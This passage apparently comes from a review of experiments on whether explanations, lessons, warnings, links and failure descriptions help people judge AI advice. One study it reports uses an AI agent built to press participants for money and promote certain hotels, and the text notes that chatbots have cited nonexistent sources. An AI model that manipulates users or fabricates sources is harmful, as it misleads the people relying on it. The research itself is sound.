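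The pupils then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematics puzzles meant for 13- and 14-year-olds, and decided whether to use each one. Four of the answers were wrong. Today's models would solve these puzzles, but the task is still a fair test of how people treat plausible advice.

| | Read the explanation | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

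Pupils who had read the explanation accepted wrong answers less often, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected right answers more often, and that difference was statistically significant. Overall, they made the right choice about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the other pupils.

With a more accurate system, the explanation would look worse. If ChatGPT had been right 90% of the time and the pupils had accepted and rejected answers at the same rates, they would have chosen correctly 62% of the time after the explanation and 77% without it. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs L, rejecting a right one costs c, and the system is right with probability q. Even if the whole difference in accepted errors was real, the explanation would pay only when

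0.072 × (1 − q) × L > 0.177 × q × c

At 90% accuracy, L would have to be about 22 times c. L might be that large for a drug dose but probably not for homework.

Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. Rejecting a wrong answer often didn't help, because pupils then had to solve the puzzle themselves, and they found the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases.

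The sample was small, and Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had read the explanation in under 30 seconds. Excluding careless readers should, if anything, have made the explanation look more useful. They also cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance, so the failure of this text doesn't show that all texts fail.

Telling people to be sceptical has had similar results. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which AI advice on classifying images got worse over time. Calls for scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

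One video may have made people's doubt more selective. In Chen and colleagues' *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 604 US adults watched either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model uses context to predict one word at a time, sampling from the likely words. Participants then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta.

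Half of Theta's answers were right, and half were self-contradictory. For example, one answer included the claims that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, that the Jamaican government has completely banned diving there, and that licensed companies take divers to see it.

Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. Those who saw the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%, a significantly larger gap. They agreed with Theta about as often overall as people who saw no video (75% compared with 76%), so the video didn't just make them more suspicious.

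This is the best evidence from these experiments that an explanation of how AI works can make people more selective. But the researchers had made half of the contradictory answers and half of the consistent ones right, so rejecting contradictory answers couldn't be expected to make people more accurate. Participants as a whole got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself, slightly worse than chance. In ordinary use, a contradiction is a good reason to look for another source, but the experiment didn't test whether the video would lead people to do so.

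### Lessons with practice

Lessons that let people practise have had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text and why they fail. The pupils also practised with prompts. They predicted whether each one would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and then revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

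Two days later, these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out important information. Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, while the others accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20 versus 10.3).

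It is less clear whether the pupils became better at telling good prompts from bad, because they also accepted slightly fewer of the good ones (74.4% compared with 79.2%). This drop is smaller than the 15-point drop for poor prompts, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The workshop may have made pupils somewhat more reluctant to accept any prompt, much as the Estonian pupils became more reluctant to accept any answer.

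Unlike the Estonian pupils, though, the workshop pupils had practised what to do next. When pupils who hadn't attended the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored 4.3 points lower on average than when they accepted one. Those who had attended showed no such drop. This suggests that the practice helped them write a usable prompt, so doubting a good one unnecessarily lowered their scores less.

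The school's timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability or in their teachers. The analysis also treated each pupil's results as independent of their classmates', which can make a difference between classes look more certain than it is. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

The study also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the practice. A two-hour lesson on prompts that didn't explain how language models work might have done just as well. In addition, the pupils' main task was to notice a poor question, which is easier to practise than noticing a false statement in a fluent answer.

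*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a game that explains training by having people play the part of a language model. Players first choose the next token using a list of probabilities, then imitate sample answers, and then pick the better of two acceptable answers. These stages correspond to pre-training and fine-tuning. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the error score that training tries to reduce.

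The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults either to play LLMimic for about 15 minutes or to watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Participants then talked to an AI agent that asked for a donation to charity, pressed them for money without a specific cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain options.

People who played the game rated their own AI literacy (their understanding of AI and ability to use it well) at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for those who watched the video. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 after the game and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video. The players' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the video group's. For example, 32.4% of the video group agreed to pay the agent that pressed them for money, and odds 42% lower would reduce that to about 22%.

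The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew they would not lose real money, so they may have paid more freely than in real life. The game seemed to make people harder to persuade in every scenario, including when the agent asked for a donation to Save the Children, and someone who turns down every request will ignore good advice as well as avoid scams.

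Fan and colleagues tested statistically whether changes in self-rated literacy or trust explained the effect on persuasion, and neither did. The game's lessons on persuasion may explain the effect better. Players wrote persuasive messages about losing weight and learned how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. This may have helped them recognise the agent's tactics, regardless of what they had learned about tokens.

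### Knowledge, trust and performance side by side

The lessons affected the three outcomes in different ways.

| Lesson | Knowledge | Trust | Handling of bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a writing assistant (Rismani and colleagues) | Higher on a quiz | No direct measure | More errors in letters |
| Text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | Higher by pupils' own account | No direct measure | No clear change, and more right answers rejected |
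| Machine video (Chen and colleagues) | Quiz without a comparison group | No clear change | Less agreement with contradictory answers |
| Workshop with practice (Clerc and colleagues) | No test | No clear change | Fewer poor prompts accepted, more follow-up questions |
| Training game (Fan and colleagues) | Higher by players' own account | Fell as much as after the history video | Less persuasion |

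Only the study of cover letters compared the groups' scores on a knowledge test, and the people who knew more made more errors. An employer who used quiz scores to choose between the training videos would have picked the longer one. Asking people whether they feel better informed has a similar weakness. In the French school, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking habits did not predict how well they used the chatbot.

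A study that measured only trust would have missed two effects of explaining how AI works. The game LLMimic and the history video lowered trust equally, but the game's players were harder to persuade than the video's viewers. The machine video changed how people responded to contradictions without clearly changing their stated trust.

### Confidence that comes from understanding

Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that understanding how the writing assistant CoAuthor works may have made people trust it too much. A clear explanation can make a system seem well made, or make users feel sure they will notice when it goes wrong. One participant who had seen the explanation said, "I am able to either use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them". People in that group also rated CoAuthor easier to use, though this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of ratings.

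Even a small rise in confidence could stop people from checking. If a check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $50, someone who puts the chance of an error at 5% will check. If an explanation lowers their estimate to 2%, they will stop, even though the system is no more accurate.

An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They showed 470 people one of the same three videos, or none, then asked them to rate whether language models have 40 mental capacities, such as intentions or memory. People who saw any video were more confident in their ratings than those who saw none (4.95 out of 7 compared with 4.47), but those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities than the other groups did. People can therefore become more confident after a lesson without all becoming more accurate.

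The machine video also made people more confident that they could get language models to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). Some of the added confidence was probably unjustified, because the video explained how models choose words rather than how to write better requests.

Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. This fits the idea that learning about AI may create false confidence, but the study compared people who already differed in AI literacy. More confident people may be more likely to learn about AI.

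The hotel scenario in the LLMimic study is more ambiguous. People who had played the game rated the booking agent more truthful than the video group did (6.17 vs. 5.31), even though it was promoting certain hotels. Fan and colleagues regard this agent as ethical and see the ratings as a sign that players could tell honest persuasion from manipulation. But the players may just as well have felt they understood the agent and become too comfortable with it.

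The Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT rejected more of its advice and were no more confident in their answers, so false confidence can't explain all the findings. The difference may be due to what the lessons covered. The pupils' text included examples of ChatGPT's errors, while the CoAuthor video focused on how the assistant produces suggestions. Explaining how a model normally works may reassure people, while listing the failures of the same kind of model may alarm them.

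### Whether the lesson fits the error

The studies also asked people to catch very different kinds of error. The researchers had planted the errors in the cover letters, so understanding how a language model works would not help people find them. It could even mislead people, because language models rarely misspell words. The longer video also explained that CoAuthor filters its suggestions. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but some people may have assumed that it also removed grammatical mistakes.

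Anyone fluent in English could have found most of these errors by reading carefully. If people lacked attention rather than knowledge, five more minutes of explanation before a timed task wouldn't help.

The machine video is more relevant to contradictions. Someone who has learned that a model builds an answer one word at a time can see how it might state a ban on diving in one sentence and contradict it in the next. A reader who thinks the answer is a stored encyclopedia article may assume they misread it. The experiment didn't ask people why they rejected contradictory answers, so this explanation is only a guess.

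The mathematics puzzles were harder because pupils couldn't tell which four of the eight solutions were wrong just from knowing that ChatGPT predicts tokens, and they often couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. Pupils who became more doubtful were therefore likely to doubt right and wrong answers alike. In the French workshop, by contrast, pupils practised judging prompts and answers before being tested on similar skills, and LLMimic taught people about persuasion before an agent tried to persuade them.

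Lessons seem to work best when they prepare people for the errors they will encounter. This pattern comes from comparing five studies with different participants, tasks and measures, and nobody predicted it. To test it, researchers could give everyone the same explanation and vary the errors, such as spelling mistakes for one group and invented facts for another. If the pattern holds, lessons about a particular system's weaknesses should improve oversight more than general accounts of how AI works.

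It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. The workshop pupils took their test after two days, and the other experiments tested people in the same session. A user who remembers that chatbots make things up may still stop checking after a month of good answers.

### Replacing the belief in written rules

None of these studies shows what happens when someone stops believing that AI follows written rules, because the researchers didn't identify people who held this belief and then correct it for only some of them. One person who received no explanation of CoAuthor said, "I need to know where it is getting the information from". That sounds like the lookup belief, but one remark can't show how such beliefs affected the letters.

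The video experiments are the most relevant evidence because their scripts directly address the rule-based mental model. All three videos explained that earlier chatbots followed rules and that current language models learn from large amounts of text. This correction can't explain why the machine video had a different effect from the other two, since all three included it.

Comparing people who saw any video with those who saw none is more relevant. People who saw no video agreed with Theta 76% of the time, and the three video groups agreed 74% to 77% of the time. So telling people that language models learn made little difference to how much they relied on one overall. But each video also contained a lot of other information, which could have hidden an effect in either direction.

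The effect could also have been too small to detect in the whole group's average. If a third of the participants believed in written rules, as in the Searchlight survey, and the correction reduced their agreement with Theta by nine percentage points, the group's average would fall by only three points, which is less than the margin of error of around five points.

In a better experiment, researchers would first ask people how they think the system works. They would then tell half of those who think it follows written rules that it learned from data, and give the other half an equally long text on another subject. Both groups would get the same information about the system's accuracy and the same practice. The researchers could then compare how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many right answers it rejected.

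Such an experiment should also test people on more than judging single answers. The belief that somebody wrote an AI system's behaviour may matter more when a manager decides how many trials to run, relies on a prompt to keep an agent away from a database, or checks whether a repair has worked. None of the lessons here included a test of those decisions.

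## Showing people where a system fails

Users who know which answers are doubtful may not need to know how the system produces them, just as drivers can slow down for an icy bridge without knowing why bridges freeze before roads. Researchers have tried attaching clues such as reasons, links and warnings to individual answers, and telling people in advance which kinds of cases a system tends to get wrong.

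### Reasons, links and contradictions

Chatbots usually add a few sentences of support to their answers, and many also add links. Both could help people catch errors, since a weak reason or an irrelevant link is a warning sign. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 US adults. Each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta got four right and four wrong, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

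| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, so people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. The table therefore shows the effect of each addition better than it shows how often people make mistakes in ordinary use.

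Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses had an explanation but no links, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so the ratings didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Links on their own raised agreement with right answers by six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. Whether explanations or links are better depends on how often the system is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed at the same rates, people with explanations would have answered 72% of the questions correctly and people with links 69%. But people with explanations would still have accepted 83% of the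 wrong answers, compared with 68% for people with links.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Others treated the presence of links as evidence, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta when it gave none. That habit is safe only if the links are good. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages, but chatbots have also cited sources that don't exist.

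Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes and then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. People can notice the contradiction without knowing how a language model works.

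Contradictions in an explanation are a promising but limited clue that the answer is wrong. Nine of the twelve wrong explanations were consistent, so a reader who looked only for contradictions would have missed most of the errors. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject.

Questioning the chatbot further may not help much either. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants then tried again with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

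### Why a stated reason looks like a rule

The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. It wrote a fluent argument for each. Users don't normally supply the answer, but the researchers found that the explanations resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they only asked the question. Kim and colleagues point out that such an explanation supports the answer but doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it.

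A hand-written program can report the actual reason for its decision. If a lender's scorecard requires 60 points, the program can print "declined: 50 points, 60 needed", which records the test it ran. A chatbot can write a similar explanation, such as "declined because your income is too low", but it generates that explanation token by token, just as it generated the decision, and income may or may not have made the difference.

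One participant complained that Theta's one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion", which suggests they expected the longer answers to do so. People with a rule-based mental model have a particular reason to read an explanation as an account of how the system reached its output, because they expect a rule behind every output. But people with a human-like mental model could make the same mistake, since we usually take a person's reasons as an account of how they decided.

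The mistake matters most when someone uses the reason to predict the next case. Suppose a chatbot rejects an expense claim "because the receipt is more than 30 days old". A manager who assumes the chatbot follows this as a rule will expect it to reject every old receipt and accept every recent one that is otherwise in order. To check whether it does, the manager would have to submit the same claim with a different date.

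### When people can see the real rule

Some models are simple enough for users to see the actual calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether this helps in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model fitted to past sales. In its simplest version, the model used only two facts:

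price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

Some participants saw these numbers, called coefficients, and others saw only the predicted price. Other groups used a version with eight facts, again with the coefficients shown or hidden. The model had learned its coefficients from data, but anyone could read it as easily as a written rule.

The formula also has an obvious weakness. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are. It therefore prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom.

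In the first experiment, people who saw the two coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's output, though following them would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The second experiment had the same result with prices closer to the US average.

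The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the model's price more than participants who saw no message, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a clear difference. Participants who saw no message still did worse when they saw the coefficients. In the third experiment, where people had estimated every price before they heard about the model, the coefficients did no measurable harm. Making an estimate first may have led people to look more carefully at each apartment.

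These results suggest that understanding how a system works is not enough for people to catch its errors. The participants could see the whole model, but a one-line warning helped them more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, however, had used the model's coefficients to work out which apartments it would overprice. Knowing the mechanism was more useful to experts looking for weaknesses in advance than to people pricing one apartment after another.

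People can also explore a model by changing the facts of a case and seeing how the prediction changes. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, let people do this while they predicted whether defendants would reoffend or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. In the reoffending tasks, participants with this feature found the AI's help more useful, but their decisions were no more accurate. They were also more likely to fixate on age and race and less likely to identify the facts that most influenced the model's predictions, so exploring a model freely may mainly confirm what people already suspect.

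### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

A system can also signal doubt without explaining anything. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of doing this with 400 people, using advice from GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing the advice. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

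One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability, in strong red below about 37% and in pink below about 61%. The last group got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out themselves.

The results for the logic questions below include only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

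| Form of advice | Switched to wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With highlighted words | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer withheld | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer clearly reduced overreliance. They also seem to have increased underreliance, though this could be due to chance. If the increases are real, highlighting would do harm with a more accurate system. If the advice were right in 90% of disagreements and people behaved as they did here, they would make the wrong choice 36% of the time with plain advice and 47% with highlighting.

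Highlighting is flawed because it marks uncertainty about words rather than claims. A model may give similar probabilities to "but" and "however", where the choice makes no difference, yet give a false name a probability close to 1. Participants knew what the colours meant but not how the researchers had chosen which words to highlight. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

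The disclaimer was the only addition that significantly improved how well people separated right advice from wrong (p = 0.04). This is surprising, because calls for scepticism had not helped in the German experiments with image classification, and people in surveys dislike general warnings. The evidence is weak, though. With three additions tested on the same task, one result at this level could easily be a fluke, and the disclaimer did not clearly improve the same measure on the bean jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

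In the bean jar task, withholding the answer meant leaving out the final calculation. Good advice then moved people's estimates in 67% of cases, compared with 91% for plain advice, and bad advice moved them in 57%, compared with 85%. Many people apparently decided the calculation wasn't worth doing. Withholding the answer protected people from bad advice only by making them less likely to use any advice.

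Participants also couldn't tell when they had judged the advice badly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made a correct decision. A manager who asks staff how sure they are would therefore learn little about how well they judged the advice.

### Describing the weak spots

Someone who has tested a system can tell people where it is weak, whereas clues attached to single answers leave them to work this out themselves. Such a warning is more specific than an overall accuracy figure or a lesson in machine learning, which Chiang and Yin (2022) studied in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make an accuracy figure easier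 to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short descriptions of how well a system does on a group of cases. They recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. A third worked alone, a third had an AI's help, and a third had the AI's help and also saw a description whenever a case belonged to a group the AI handled poorly. One description might be that the AI confuses two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time.

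The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance to control where it failed. Each participant saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases from one group where it was weak, and 1 of 5 from another.

The woodpecker results are the best evidence that the descriptions help. People who had the AI but no description did worse on woodpeckers than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. Those who also saw the description did significantly better than people with the AI alone, even though it didn't explain why the AI confused the birds.

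The other results are less impressive. On the reviews and the birds, people with descriptions were more accurate overall than people with no AI, but not significantly more accurate than people with the AI alone. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. On the satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help, so they had little room to improve.

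In the review task, participants left much of a correct description unused. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time on a group of reviews, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on the weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Always following the AI would have scored 73%, and participants with descriptions averaged less than that. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do when they learned that the AI was probably wrong. An instruction to choose the other answer might have worked better than a percentage.

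### Teaching people when to rely on a system

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, turned descriptions of this kind into instructions and taught them to people before they started work. The task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. On average, the AI was right 78% of the time and people 72%.

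The researchers first recorded what people answered alone and when they chose to use the AI. A program then searched for groups of similar photographs where a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors:

gain = errors people make by habit − errors they would make by following the rule

This accounts for people's weaknesses as well as the AI's. The AI was right on only 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights, but someone who is right on 55% of them should still follow it. A list of only the AI's failures would lead that person to reject its answers on photographs where it is more accurate than they are.

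A language model then described each group. It first described one group as highways at night in any weather. The program searched for photographs that matched this description but were outside the group, and found a busy city street at night. After two such rounds, the description had narrowed to a clear and uncongested highway at night.

In the lessons, people tried an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the rule with more examples. They repeated any lessons they got wrong. This training raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no training.

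The same method had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 69% of the time. Showing the rules next to each answer without the lessons made people less accurate. One possible reason is that people who know GPT-3.5 is weak on a subject may still not know the right answer, whereas people who ignore the AI's answer about a photograph can look at the photograph again. Each answer also came with a one-sentence explanation, which may have persuaded people to accept it. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so rules about its weak subjects would be useless for a current chatbot.

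People don't always find such groups without help. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe for themselves where an AI failed, and only half did so correctly. That half also made better decisions, though they may simply have been more attentive.

### Practising on a system's mistakes

Programmers learn a lot about a program by finding and fixing its bugs. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether something similar would help users of a learned system. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on eight reviews out of ten. The AI also coloured the ten words that seemed to matter most to its verdict.

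Participants judged ten reviews, then eight more, then another ten. For most, the middle eight were the debugging exercise, in which they corrected the coloured words, said whether the AI's verdict was right, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
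| Switched to the AI's right advice | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right answer against the AI's wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

Debugging brought no improvement on any of these measures, and the drop in correct decisions was statistically significant. It is less clear that debugging caused the drop, because these figures compare the same people at two points in a session that lasted 51 minutes on average, and they may have been tired by the later one. The changes also did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group.

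The exercise may also have misled people about how accurate the AI was. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews but only a fifth of the others, so it performed much worse in the exercise than it did afterwards. He and colleagues think that seeing its weaknesses early put people off. However, people thought it was right on about six reviews out of ten both before and after the exercise, when the true figure was eight.

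The coloured words were another problem, because the researchers decided which colours were correct by following published guidelines for spotting fake reviews. Participants therefore learned how a careful reader should weigh the word "hotel", not which reviews this AI got wrong. Their corrections also didn't change the AI. Programmers learn how a program will behave next time by finding the line responsible for a bug and changing it, but recolouring a word in an explanation neither finds the cause of an error nor changes it.

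### A good list and a wrong picture of the machine

These experiments did not vary whether people thought somebody had written the system's behaviour, so they can't show whether being wrong about this matters once someone knows where the system fails. But the woodpecker result suggests that it often doesn't. Someone who thinks a programmer got the woodpecker rule wrong and someone who knows that the AI learned from photographs will both check the woodpeckers, because they only need to know where the AI fails, not how it works.

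The belief that errors are faults in particular instructions matters more for errors that aren't on the list. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, of which 60 belong to groups listed with a warning. It is right on 20% of those 60 and 95% of the other 940, so it makes 48 errors in the listed groups and 47 elsewhere, and its overall accuracy is about 90%. A person who holds this belief may assume the list is complete and check only the listed cases. Even if they correct every error there, about half of all the errors will remain.

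Cases unlike those in the tests are a further risk, because nobody has measured how well the system handles them. People don't reliably become more careful with such cases. Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with the AI less often about unfamiliar kinds of defendant than about familiar ones, but more often about unfamiliar kinds of biography.

A list of known failures may also puzzle people who think of AI as programmed rules, because they would expect the developer to have fixed them. They might conclude that the developer is careless or that the list must be out of date. But Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews with practitioners who had often caused unrelated failures when they tried to fix one problem.

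The developer can address much of this by retesting each new version and sending users an updated list. If the list names the version it describes and gives the error rate outside the listed groups, users have a reason to check some unlisted cases and to stop relying on the old list after an update, even if they still believe that a programmer wrote every answer.
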